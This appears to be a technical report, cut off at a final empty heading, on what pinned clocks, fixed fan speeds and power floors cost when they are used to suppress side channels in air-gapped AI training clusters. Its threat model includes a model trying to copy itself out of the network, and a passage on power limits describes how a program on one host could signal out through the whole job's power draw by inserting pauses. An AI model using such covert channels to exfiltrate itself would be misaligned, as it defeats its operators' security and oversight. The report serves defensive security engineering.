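# What fixed clocks, fixed fan speeds and power floors cost in large AI training runs

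## The settings, the signals they suppress and the costs to count

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless connection to any network outside its site. Governments have long used air gaps to protect secrets, and the companies that train the largest AI models may need them too. In the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues propose an air-gapped network for training models that a hostile state might spend up to a billion dollars to steal. The threats they consider also include a model that tries to copy itself out of the network.

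An air gap stops network traffic, but a working processor still draws current, gives off heat, drives its fans and emits electromagnetic radiation. These physical signals, called emanations, vary with the work. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026) describes TEMPEST, the US National Security Agency's code name for the problem, as the risk that an attacker observes a device's emanations and reconstructs what it was processing. A leak is a side channel if it is accidental, and a covert channel if software inside the machine varies the signal on purpose to send data out.

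Four physical routes matter for a training cluster:

- **Power.** The current a machine draws follows its workload, and someone with a meter on the supply line can see the changes from outside.
- **Heat.** The same changes in workload warm and cool the machine and the air around it, slowly, and a nearby temperature sensor can register them.
- **Sound.** Fans speed up and slow down as the machine heats and cools, which alters their pitch and loudness enough for a microphone to pick up.
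- **Electromagnetic fields.** Switching currents in chips, memory and wiring give off radio waves and magnetic fields that a nearby receiver can detect.

*BitWhisper* (2015) gave the first detailed academic results on heat as a channel between computers, and *Fansmitter* (2016) made the case for fan noise. What an eavesdropper could gain depends heavily on the channel's speed. At 5 kilobits per second, the raw weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to send, according to *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An encryption key of a few hundred bits would take a fraction of a second at the same rate. Accidental leaks can also reveal useful facts. *Energon* (2025) found that the power readings of a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI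 training) rise with the number of blocks in the model it is running, so the readings give some indication of the model's size.

### Three firmware settings

Firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, can hold some of these signals steady. The candidate settings are pinned clocks, fixed fan speeds and power floors.

A chip normally adjusts its own clock frequency and voltage from moment to moment, to save energy when work is light and to stay within its power and temperature limits when work is heavy. This is called dynamic frequency scaling, and it makes the clock speed, and so a program's running time, depend on the work itself. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) describes how, on ordinary CPUs, a power limit turns differences in power draw into differences in running time, which other software can easily measure. Programmers had defended cryptographic code against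 timing attacks by making it take the same time whatever the data, but *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) explains that data-dependent clocks undermine this defence. GPUs behave similarly. *Hot Pixels* (2023) treats speed, power and heat as a three-way trade-off, in which a chip that limits one of them gives something up in the others.

Clock pinning locks the frequency at one value. It flattens the variation in speed, but it leaves most of the variation in power alone. A standard approximation for the power that a chip spends on switching is

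$$P \approx \alpha C V^2 f,$$

where $f$ is the clock frequency, $V$ the voltage, $C$ the electrical capacitance of the circuits in use and $\alpha$ the share of them that switch in each cycle. Pinning fixes $f$ and, in practice, more or less fixes $V$. The workload still sets $\alpha$ and $C$, so a pinned GPU draws less power when it has less to do, and its heat and the strength of its radio emissions follow. The pinned value also has to be one that the chip can hold under its heaviest load, or the chip will slow down anyway. That is where the cost in speed comes from.

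(Designers of security chips once tried the reverse, varying clock and voltage at random to confuse an eavesdropper. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016) called the results preliminary, partly because the clock frequency can show up in the power trace.)

By default, a controller speeds up the fans as temperatures rise. Fixing the speed keeps the fan noise the same whatever the chips are doing, which closes the acoustic channel through the fans. The other three channels stay open, and heat may even leak more information. The temperature rise of the air passing through a rack is roughly proportional to the rack's power divided by the airflow. Automatic control increases the airflow as the power rises, which offsets part of the temperature change. Without that offset, the exhaust temperature tracks the power draw more closely.

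A power floor is a minimum power draw that a GPU maintains by burning energy when it has too little real work. NVIDIA's GB200, a recent data-centre GPU, has one built in. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes a profile with four main settings: the floor, the rate at which power may rise, the rate at which it may fall, and a "stop delay", which is how long an idle GPU stays at the floor before it ramps down. NVIDIA added the feature to protect the electricity grid, not for secrecy, but a floor also flattens the power signal. It steadies the heat output too, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Any variation above the floor remains.

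None of the three settings does much against electromagnetic leaks, because memory and data links still radiate with every transfer. The usual remedy is shielding.

### One step of training

The power signal deserves a closer look, because large training runs produce a very strong one without anybody intending it.

In synchronous training, all the GPUs work through the same sequence together. At the start of each step, every GPU runs the model on its share of a batch of data (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). This takes a lot of arithmetic, and the GPU runs close to its thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power the maker rates it for. The GPUs then exchange results through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the changes calculated by all the GPUs and sends the total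 back to each one. While data moves across the network, the arithmetic units have little to do and power drops. Each GPU then applies the update, so that all copies of the model match again, and the next step begins. No GPU can go on until the slowest has finished. The job also pauses occasionally to save a copy of the model to storage, which causes another dip in power.

The depth of the dips depends on the job. Choukse and colleagues write that power during the exchange can fall close to the idle level. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model that other researchers fitted to published measurements. In that model, power falls by only about 30%, and the compute phase fills 55 to 80% of each step. Overlap probably explains part of the difference, because software that exchanges some results while computation is still running shortens the idle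 stretch.

The timing of the power swings is better established. Choukse and colleagues examined power readings from a large job on H100s, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, and found the swings concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues put the typical rate at about one training step per second.

A single GPU's dips in power would be lost in the noise of a large site if the GPUs all dipped at different times. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each vary by some number of watts. If they vary independently, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and the total varies by only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ times as much as one GPU. If they vary together, the total varies 10,000 times as much, so synchronisation makes the rhythm a hundred times stronger at the site's meter, and that factor grows with the cluster. On a single A100, which has no other GPUs to wait for, Kimpson and colleagues saw the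 rhythm change a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

The equipment between the chips and the grid does not remove the rhythm either. Tests on a small bench in *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) showed that power supplies damp fast fluctuations and let slow ones through, and one cycle a second is very slow for power electronics. GPUs drift apart in timing by a few milliseconds, which is little compared with a one-second training step. So the rhythm shows at the rack, the building and, for the largest jobs, the grid, where the swings can reach tens of megawatts.

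In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues could detect an undisguised training run at least 96% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate, from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second. The exact percentage deserves some caution because measurements from real facilities are proprietary, so they had to simulate them. Grid operators already treat the rhythm as an engineering problem, so its existence is not in doubt.

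Of the three settings, only the power floor acts directly on this rhythm. Fixed clocks could make it slightly easier to spot, because they make the duration of training steps more consistent.

### The three costs

The baseline for every estimate is the same cluster on default settings, with clocks and fans under automatic control and no power floor. There are three costs to count against that baseline.

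*Throughput loss* is the percentage fall in training work done per hour. If $R_0$ is the rate on default settings and $R$ the rate with the new setting, the loss is

$$L = 1 - \frac{R}{R_0}.$$

A 5% loss in training rate makes a run take about 5.3% longer, since $1/0.95 \approx 1.053$. Some studies report the increase in run time instead of the loss in rate. The two percentages are close when the loss is small, but the gap widens as the loss grows.

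*Extra energy* is the change in average power multiplied by the hours of operation. It makes sense to count it per hour rather than per finished model, because the throughput loss already covers the work that did not get done. Extra energy can be negative, as when a cluster's clocks are pinned low and it uses less electricity than before. This saving isn't worth it if the GPUs then do less work, because the buildings and chips cost far more than the electricity.

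*Extra peak power* is the rise in the highest draw that the site must be able to supply. Circuit breakers respond to how long an overload lasts as well as to its size, so in effect they limit a moving average of the draw. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, give the example of a power panel that tolerates a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within 60 seconds at 40%. A setting can therefore use up a site's capacity without raising the momentary maximum. For example, a GPU that draws 1,000 watts for 70% of each step and 700 watts for the rest averages 910 watts. A 900-watt floor raises the average to 970 watts, while the maximum stays at 1,000. If the site's supply is fixed and it has no spare power, it must run fewer GPUs or run them slower to offset the extra 60 watts per GPU.

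### The reference cluster

This report applies percentages to the cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe in a paper Meta published in May 2026, because they report its power use in unusual detail. The cluster has about 83,000 GB200 GPUs and a power budget of 150 megawatts, spread over five buildings of around 30 megawatts each.

The maker allows each GPU to draw up to 1,200 watts. Meta planned the site around a limit of 960 watts because running each GPU slightly slower leaves power for more GPUs, and the cluster gets more done overall. After measuring real workloads, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2 to 3%. At that limit, the GPUs together can draw just under 85 megawatts, or 56% of the total power budget. The rest covers processors, memory, network switches, storage, cooling racks and some reserve. The whole budget comes to about 1.8 kilowatts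 per GPU.

The site uses both liquid and air cooling. Liquid carries heat away from the GPUs, but the buildings have no central supply of cooling water, so each rack of 36 GPUs has two more racks beside it that transfer the heat from the liquid to the air of the hall. Some smaller components rely on air alone. Fans therefore matter at this site even though the GPUs are liquid-cooled. They would matter less in a newer building with its own water loop.

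The worked examples assume that one training job occupies all the GPUs and that the power limit is 1,020 watts. Meta has written software that fills the dips in power with dummy computation, but it is switched off in the baseline.

### Where the figures come from

No public study appears to have measured what any of these settings costs when a training cluster uses it as a security measure. Research on emanations mostly covers the building and the enclosure. MIRI proposes enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and inspections. Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding and power conditioning against emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations.

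Measurements on actual GPUs come a little closer. Kimpson and colleagues measured lost throughput, but on only one A100, and the loss came from changes to the training schedule, not to clocks, fans or power floors. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) reports another study on a single A100. The platform did not let the researchers lock the clock or cap the power, so they could only record the frequency at which the chip ran.

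The estimates therefore have to come from studies of energy saving and of smoothing power for the grid. A GPU pinned at a given frequency loses the same speed whether the operator wants a lower electricity bill or secrecy, but these studies choose their settings for different goals. An energy-saving study picks the most efficient clock and may change it between jobs or even within a step, whereas a security setting must stay fixed. Grid studies also have a looser target. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, a utility accepts swings of 10 megawatts from a 100-megawatt job. An eavesdropper could learn a good deal from swings that size, so a floor that satisfies the grid may be too low for security, and its published cost would then be an underestimate.

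## How one slow node delays the whole job

A training step ends only when the slowest GPU has finished its share of the work. Giladi, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *DropCompute*, model the length of a step as

$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_N) + T_c,$$

where $T_i$ is the time node $i$ needs for its share of the computing, $N$ is the number of nodes and $T_c$ is the time it takes to exchange results. A node here means any unit that can run at its own speed. In the estimates below it is a single GPU, because firmware sets clocks and power limits separately for each one.

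Because of the maximum, it matters a great deal whether a setting slows all the nodes equally or each by a different amount. Suppose every node needs $t$ seconds on default settings, and a new setting slows node $i$ by a common fraction $c$ plus an individual fraction $x_i$:

$$T_i = t\,(1 + c + x_i).$$

The computing part of the step then takes longer by the fraction

$$D = c + \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_N).$$

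If every node is 3% slower, $c$ is 3%, all the $x_i$ are zero and $D$ is 3%. If one node is 3% slower and the other 82,999 run at full speed, $c$ is zero but the largest $x_i$ is 3%, so $D$ is again 3%. The job slows as much as in the first case, even though the cluster has lost almost none of its computing capacity.

In both cases 3% is an upper limit for the step as a whole, because the exchange of results may not slow down. If computing takes up 80% of a step, a 3% delay in computing lengthens the step by 2.4%. The worked figures below are calculated as if computing took up the whole step. They are increases in step time, so a figure of 4.4% means that throughput falls by 4.2%.

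The slowdown can be mild or extreme. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Amazon in which one network adapter had failed. The communication software rerouted the traffic through another GPU's adapter, so the job didn't crash, but each step took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4, a 3.6% slowdown. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a far worse case, in which step time in a job on about 4,000 GPUs jumped from about 4 seconds to more than 200. The cause was slow computation in two of the groups that each process their own share of the batch. The job returned to normal speed after the operators excluded the affected nodes.

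### How the delay grows with the number of nodes

Now suppose that every node has its own random slowdown. Let the $x_i$ be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The chance that a single draw lies more than $z$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so among $N$ draws about $N e^{-z^2/2}$ lie above that point. This number drops to one when $z = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is therefore a first estimate of the largest draw. It is a little too high, because the true tail of the distribution is thinner than $e^{-z^2/2}$. Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2018), in *On the cover time of the emerging giant*, a mathematics paper about random walks, give the standard formula with its correction:

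$$E[\max x_i] \approx s\left(\sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8 \ln N}}\right),$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant.

For 10,000 nodes, the first term is 4.29 and the correction is 0.42, so the slowest node is on average 3.87 standard deviations slower than the mean. For the 83,000 GPUs of the reference cluster, the terms are 4.76 and 0.40, so the slowest GPU is on average 4.36 standard deviations slower. With $s = 1\%$, the expected delay is about 3.9% for 10,000 nodes and about 4.4% for 83,000 GPUs. The delay on the larger cluster is greater than if every GPU ran 4% slower, even though a 1% variation would be hard to notice on any one machine.

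An eightfold increase in the number of nodes adds only half a percentage point to the delay. The spread matters much more, because the delay is proportional to it. Since the number of nodes has so little effect, the exact definition of a node isn't critical. When several GPUs share one copy of the model, Giladi and colleagues count copies instead of GPUs. With 64 GPUs to a copy, the reference cluster would hold about 1,300 copies, and the multiplier would be 3.3 instead of 4.4. But $s$ would then have to be the spread between copies, and a copy's time already reflects its own slowest GPU, so the delay would fall by less than the change in the multiplier implies.

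These figures are relative to a perfectly uniform cluster, which doesn't exist, so they can't be taken too literally. If nodes on default settings already vary with standard deviation $s_0$, and a new setting adds independent variation $s_1$, the combined spread is $\sqrt{s_0^2 + s_1^2}$. With both at 1%, the new setting adds a delay of only 1.8% on the reference cluster, because the job was already waiting for slow nodes. A setting that reduces existing variation can also offset some of the slowdown it causes. Liu and colleagues report that fixing the frequency of the servers' CPUs, instead of letting it scale dynamically, can make training both faster and steadier.

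The other limit is the assumption that delays follow a normal distribution. The longest delay depends on the distribution's tail, and real delays often have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. In simulations by Giladi and colleagues, normally distributed delays made the average step 30% longer than one worker would have needed alone. Log-normal delays with the same mean and variance, which are occasionally very long, made it 50% longer. Faults and overheating can produce such outliers, but a deliberately randomised setting need not, because its designer chooses the distribution.

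### Identical and randomised settings

An operator who wants to obscure the power signal can let each GPU vary its clock at random, instead of locking every clock at one value, so that an eavesdropper picks up noise. Security-chip designers tried this on single chips. On a synchronous cluster, it delays the whole job because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one.

Take a fixed clock that makes every GPU 3% slower, and compare it with random clocks that make GPUs 3% slower on average, with a standard deviation of 1%. The expected increases in step time are:

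| Setting | 10,000 GPUs | 83,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fixed clocks | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Separate random clock on each GPU, drawn once per step | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Separate random clock on each GPU, redrawn 100 times per step | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| One random schedule shared by all GPUs | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The second option is still worse when the range is capped. Suppose each GPU's slowdown is random and uniformly distributed between zero and 5%. The average GPU is then 2.5% slower, but among 83,000 GPUs at least one will almost certainly be very close to 5% slower, and the whole job will run at that speed. The operator could have fixed every clock at 5% slower, finished at the same time and used less electricity, because a GPU that finishes early has spent extra energy only to wait. Chung, Gu and colleagues (2023) built a system that slows down GPUs that would otherwise wait. In the tests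 reported in *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training*, it cut energy use by up to 30% with little or no loss of speed.

Randomising clocks separately also masks the signal poorly at the site's meter, because the random noise would mostly cancel out while the synchronised power swings of training add up in full. The noise might still help hide the signal from a receiver right beside a single machine.

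The third row of the table follows from averaging. If a GPU redraws its clock $k$ times within a step, its total time is the sum of $k$ short pieces. Each piece lasts about $t/k$ and has a standard deviation of $st/k$. Since the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is

$$\sqrt{k} \times \frac{st}{k} = \frac{st}{\sqrt{k}},$$

so the spread shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Giladi and colleagues derive the same result for micro-batches, the small portions of data that a GPU processes one after another within a step. With 100 redraws, a 1% spread becomes 0.1%, and the penalty on the reference cluster falls from 4.4% to 0.4%.

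It would be hard to do much better than that, because changing the frequency of an NVIDIA GPU through its standard software interface takes around 10 milliseconds, according to Chung and colleagues, which allows about 100 changes in a one-second step. The averaging also works only while GPUs run independently, and many jobs synchronise some of their GPUs much more often than once a step. In tensor parallelism, for example, several GPUs split each layer of the model and combine their results after every layer. If eight GPUs work this way and change their clocks about once per layer, each layer takes as long as the slowest of the eight, which on average is 1.4 standard deviations slower than the mean. No number of redraws removes that delay, so the penalty in the third row would be at least 1.4% instead of 0.4%.

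GPUs don't have to wait for each other if they all follow the same random schedule of clock speeds, perhaps generated from a shared secret key, because they speed up and slow down together. Individual steps vary in length, but on average they take 3% longer, the same increase as with identical fixed clocks.

Partial sharing also reduces the penalty. In a proof, *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) splits each of a set of equally correlated normal variables into a part common to all and a part of its own. The common part is the same for every variable, so only the individual parts determine which is largest. If a fraction $\rho$ of the variance is common, the penalty is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 90% in common, the 4.4% becomes 1.4%. Frieze and colleagues note that, for large numbers of variables, independence is the worst case.

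Garbage collection delays training jobs in a similar way. Python, the language in which most training code is written, occasionally pauses a program to free unused memory. The pauses last hundreds of milliseconds and come at different times on different workers, and each one stalls the entire job. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of training jobs at ByteDance, describes a fix that makes all the workers pause together. On a job with 128 copies of the model, pausing together every 500 steps improved performance by 12.6%, though some of that gain may have come from pausing less often.

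A shared random schedule also masks the training rhythm better, because its noise adds up across GPUs just as the rhythm does. But anyone who learns the schedule can subtract the noise, a weakness that identical fixed clocks avoid because they don't rely on a secret.

### Evidence from large training jobs

The best public data on step times at this scale comes from *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues at Meta and Harvard, 2025), which reports on a production job that ran on more than 64,000 GPUs. The job's median step took 19.3 seconds, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 17.6 and 21.6 seconds, so a slow step took about 12% longer than a typical one.

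Independent random differences between GPUs cannot explain the 12%, so it is not the straggler penalty in the formula. The largest of 64,000 independent normal draws barely changes from one step to the next, and its 95th percentile is only about 0.55 standard deviations above its median. Even with $s$ as high as 22%, which would make the median step nearly twice as long as a typical GPU needs, the 95th percentile would be only about 6% above the median. Most of the variation must come from conditions that affect many GPUs at once or from occasional long delays. The network is a likely source of both. In separate tests, Golden and colleagues found that the slowest exchanges between servers took up to ten times as long as the average one.

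They also compared this job with one on 16,000 GPUs and found that computing time varied about twice as much in the larger job. The formula's multiplier rises by only 8% between those sizes, so the number of GPUs alone can't explain the difference. The cause could be heavier tails at scale, or just other differences between the two jobs.

Large jobs often use pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each stage its own GPUs. PRISM is a statistical model that simulates such a job operation by operation. In one set of simulations, a single GPU ran at 1200 MHz, a speed that some GPUs in Meta's fleet do fall to, while the rest ran normally. The 95th percentile of step time rose by 6.9% to 18.3%, depending on which of four pipeline stages contained the slow GPU. When the researchers forced real GPUs down to 1200 MHz, the four positions ranked in the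 same order by slowdown.

A single slow GPU can therefore significantly delay the job, though less than the formula would suggest. If all the work scaled with the clock, the slow GPU would need 25% more time than GPUs running at 1,500 MHz and 65% more than GPUs running at 1,980 MHz. The actual delay is smaller partly because some of the work depends on memory or the network and does not speed up with the clock, and partly because of slack, which is time a GPU would have spent waiting anyway. Slack also explains why the slow GPU's position mattered so much.

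ByteDance's data looks quite different. Lin and colleagues analysed 3,079 training jobs from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They used the recorded start and finish times of individual operations to simulate how long each job would have taken if all operations of the same type had lasted equally long. By that measure, stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours.

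Faulty machines explained more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, although those jobs ran at about a third of their proper speed. Much more often, the software had divided the work unevenly. In 39% of jobs, most of the slowdown came from the last pipeline stage, which has an extra calculation to do. In another 21%, the likely cause was that some GPUs had received longer texts than others. A GPU with too much work delays the whole job just as a slow GPU does, but no firmware setting will fix an uneven division of work.

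Larger jobs were not slowed more, but the formula predicts only a small difference. Going from 128 GPUs to 5,000 raises the multiplier from about 2.6 to 3.7, so with a spread of 1%, the larger job's slowdown should be about one percentage point greater. That would be too small to see in this data, where the affected jobs took 28% longer on average. Lin and colleagues add that ByteDance's engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more closely, and that jobs with long texts, which have the worst stragglers, tend to be small.

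Their conclusion about hardware may not hold everywhere. They had to discard more than 60% of the jobs, including those that crashed repeatedly, and their method could miss a slow GPU inside a tensor-parallel group. At Amazon, Liu and colleagues found that screening out slow nodes cut the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1%, so hardware must have been the main cause there. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which slow hardware or network links affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by 35% on average. But that study covered only 27 jobs of this size, on a cluster where jobs competed for the network, whereas ByteDance had a dedicated, generously sized network and already ran health checks on its machines. Systematic screening probably reduces slow hardware from a serious problem to a small one.

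Searching for a slow node works because slow hardware tends to stay slow. Devraj, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating ALLREDUCE with a Persistent Straggler*, ran small training jobs on four or eight GPUs and found one GPU that came last in 98% of iterations. Such a machine can be found even among tens of thousands of GPUs, because it joins each exchange last and so spends the least time in it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that uses this to find it, and an operator can then take it out of the job. Removing a machine doesn't help when clocks are randomised, because a different healthy GPU comes last in every step.

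### How much slack helps

Slack exists because work never divides perfectly. Chung and colleagues searched for the most even way to split various models into pipeline stages. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the slowest of eight stages still took 3% longer than the fastest. The gap was 10% for Bloom, which is similar in size, and 25% for versions of both models with 3 billion parameters. A GPU in the lightest stage can be slower by roughly this gap before it delays the others. Data exchanges that overlap with computing also leave some slack.

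This slack protects a job well against one slightly slow GPU, which will probably be in a stage with time to spare. It helps much less when every GPU has its own random slowdown. Suppose the reference cluster runs a pipeline of eight stages, and all but the slowest have ample slack. The slowest stage still has about 10,400 GPUs, and the slowest of those is expected to be 3.9 standard deviations slower than average, compared with 4.4 for the whole cluster, which reduces the penalty by only half a percentage point.

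Slack of this kind doesn't help when all GPUs slow down by the same proportion, because the GPUs in the slowest stage slow down too and the step gets longer in proportion. The slowdown from identical settings therefore depends on how much slower a single GPU does its share of the work, not on the number of GPUs, the shape of the tail or the layout of the pipeline. Studies of a few GPUs can measure this single-GPU slowdown.

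### Spreading a power cut evenly

Meta applies the same logic to power limits. If a site has to cut $P$ watts from a job on $N$ GPUs, Ardestani and colleagues recommend reducing every GPU's power by $P/N$ watts instead of reducing a smaller group of $Q$ GPUs by $P/Q$ watts each. The deeper cut would slow the smaller group more, and the whole job would slow to that group's pace.

Meta projects that lowering the power limit on a GB200 from 1,200 watts to 1,000 reduces its performance by 5%, and that lowering it to 900 watts reduces it by 12%. Suppose the reference cluster starts at 1,200 watts per GPU and must cut 16.6 megawatts. Taking 200 watts from each of the 83,000 GPUs slows the job by 5%. Taking 300 watts from only two-thirds of them yields the same planned saving but slows the whole job by 12%. Performance falls faster as the limit gets lower, which adds to the penalty of concentrating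 the cuts.

In practice, the uneven cut would save more power than planned, because the GPUs without a new limit draw less while they wait. When Meta lowered the power limit of one host in a training job, the power draw of all the other hosts fell too. This suggests that a malicious program on a single host could vary the power draw of an entire job by working more slowly at chosen moments. Fixed clocks would not prevent that, because a program can always insert pauses.

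Operators cannot always spread a power reduction evenly across a job, because the job extends over many power panels and only the racks connected to a panel can relieve it when it nears its limit. Meta's control software lowers those racks' power limits gradually, starting with smaller jobs, so that a local shortage is less likely to slow a job that fills the site. A security setting avoids this problem because the operator can apply it to every GPU before training starts.

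The operator should equalise the GPUs' speed, which equal power limits do not guarantee. Chips of the same model differ slightly in manufacture and temperature, so they reach different clock frequencies on the same power. When Golden and colleagues ran identical matrix multiplications on thousands of GPUs of the same type, running times varied by between 1.6% and 14%, depending on the type and the cluster. Pinning all the GPUs to a common clock frequency removes much of that variation, if every chip can sustain that frequency. The job then loses less speed than it appears to, because its faster GPUs were already waiting for the slower ones.

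## Fixed clocks and the speed they give up

Under dynamic frequency scaling, a GPU raises its clock until it meets a limit, which in heavy work is usually power. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, recorded this on two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, as they multiplied large matrices in a water-cooled cluster. The clocks and power draw rose together until the draw passed the chip's 300-watt rating, and the controller then lowered the clock until the draw fell back below that level. One chip settled at about 1,440 MHz and the other at about 1,327 MHz, an 8% difference in speed, although they were the same model, had the same temperature and drew nearly the same power. Manufacturing varies, so some chips leak more current or need more voltage for a given clock speed, and they reach the power limit at a lower clock speed.

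A chip with a fixed clock still slows down if it would otherwise exceed its power or temperature limit. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* that an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, held every clock setting they tried up to 1,590 MHz, but not the top setting of 1,980 MHz. On a cluster of 12 V100s where Sinha and colleagues could fix the clocks, speeds varied about as much as they did without fixed clocks, probably because the power limit still held the slower chips below their setting.

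A clock pinned for security must therefore be low enough for the worst chip to hold on the heaviest work, in the hottest place and on the hottest day. If one chip can't hold it, that chip's clock varies with the work again, which reopens the leak, and every other GPU has to wait for it.

### What a lower clock saves and costs

Power rises faster than speed because a chip needs a higher voltage to run reliably at a higher clock. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, switching power, which is proportional to $V^2 f$, rises with the cube of the clock. Lowering the clock by 10% then cuts switching power by 27%, since $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. At low clocks the voltage is already near its minimum, so power falls only in proportion to the clock. Some of the draw, such as the memory's, hardly depends on the processor clock. In tests of text generation by Ma and colleagues, reducing the clock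 setting to a fifth lowered power by a factor of only about 1.5.

Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026), in *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, ran the experiment closest to a security pin. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four A100s in one server, and held all four GPUs at a single clock speed throughout. The table below compares two of their reported settings with the maximum of 1,410 MHz. The average power figures are calculated from the other two columns.

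| Clock setting | Training time | GPU energy for the same work | Average GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,290 MHz (8.5% lower) | +5% | −9% | −13% |
| 1,170 MHz (17% lower) | +18% | −22% | −34% |

The throughput losses are 4.8% and 15.3%. The lower of the two settings used the least energy of any tested. At settings below it, the GPUs ran for so much longer that total energy use rose again.

If training time were inversely proportional to the clock and the GPUs averaged 1,410 MHz on default settings, the 1,290 MHz setting should have added 9.3%, but it added 5%. The 1,170 MHz setting should have added 20.5%, which is much closer to the 18% measured. The power limit probably kept the GPUs from averaging 1,410 MHz. An average of around 1,370 MHz would account for both results to within about a percentage point, and the measurements varied by up to 2% between runs. If the cause were instead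 work that doesn't depend on the clock, both settings should have fallen short of the prediction by a similar proportion.

Estimates of the speed lost to a fixed clock should start from the clock that the GPUs actually reach under load, not the maximum in the specification. Measured that way, training speed on four GPUs falls almost exactly in proportion to the clock.

The experiment applies to security use better than most because the clock stayed fixed whatever the GPUs were doing. Its weaknesses are its small size and old chip. Four GPUs in one server exchange data quickly, so nearly all the training time is computation, which a lower clock slows. A large cluster usually spends more of each step on communication, so a lower clock should slow it a little less.

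Energy-saving systems do better by changing the clock speed during a step. Braga and colleagues built one that slows down only the GPUs that would otherwise wait. Across twelve models, it improved energy efficiency by 17% on average and increased training time by 4%. This approach wouldn't work as a security setting, because the changes in clock speed would reveal the start and end of each phase to anyone able to detect them.

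Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), researchers at NVIDIA, tested fixed clocks on the GB200, the chip in the reference cluster. Their paper, *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, covers a different, later stage of training, in which the model writes answers and learns from their scores. They set one clock for writing and another for learning. On 32 GB200s, clocks of 1,800 and 1,500 MHz, against a default peak of 2,062 MHz, reduced throughput by 1.8%. On 16 GB200s with a different model, clocks of 1,875 and 1,020 MHz reduced it by 0.7%.

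Halving the clock during learning can slow the run so little only if learning takes up a small part of the total time, or if something other than the clock limits its speed. These results are therefore weak evidence about pre-training, the long first stage that fills the largest clusters. They do suggest that a site that fixes its clocks for pre-training could keep the same setting for reinforcement learning and lose very little speed.

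### Work that a lower clock barely slows

A GPU's memory has its own clock, which doesn't change when the processor's clock is fixed. Whether an operation slows down at a lower processor clock depends on how much arithmetic it does for each byte it fetches from memory. According to Ma and colleagues, an H200 can do about 206 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If an operation needs fewer calculations per byte, the processor spends time waiting for data, and slowing it down reduces the wait rather than lengthening the operation. Operations that need more than 206 keep the processor busy, so they take longer as the clock falls.

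Text generation is the standard example of work limited by memory speed. To produce each word or part of a word, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters and does little arithmetic with each of them. Ma and colleagues found that cutting the H200's clock to 780 MHz, less than half its maximum, usually reduced throughput by about 1% or less for outputs of around 1,000 tokens. The loss was small partly because the GPU was sometimes idle until the host computer launched the next operation. A well-tuned training program would have fewer of these gaps.

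Speed differences between chips also depend on the type of work. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested the A100s in a German computing centre repeatedly for months. Speeds varied by just under 5% in matrix multiplication, where they closely followed the clock, but by less than 0.05% in a test that mainly moved data to and from memory.

Communication between GPUs, like memory access, tolerates a low clock because the network limits its speed. Ardestani and colleagues treat the communication phases of training on GB200s as insensitive to power limits. But large language models rely heavily on matrix multiplication, and in the tests on four A100s, the forward and backward passes took roughly 90% of the time or more. The weight update and the exchange of results together took 3 to 11%. Phases that tolerate a low clock therefore only modestly reduce the slowdown in pre-training,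 unless the job is large enough for communication to take up a substantial part of each step.

### What power limits reveal about clocks

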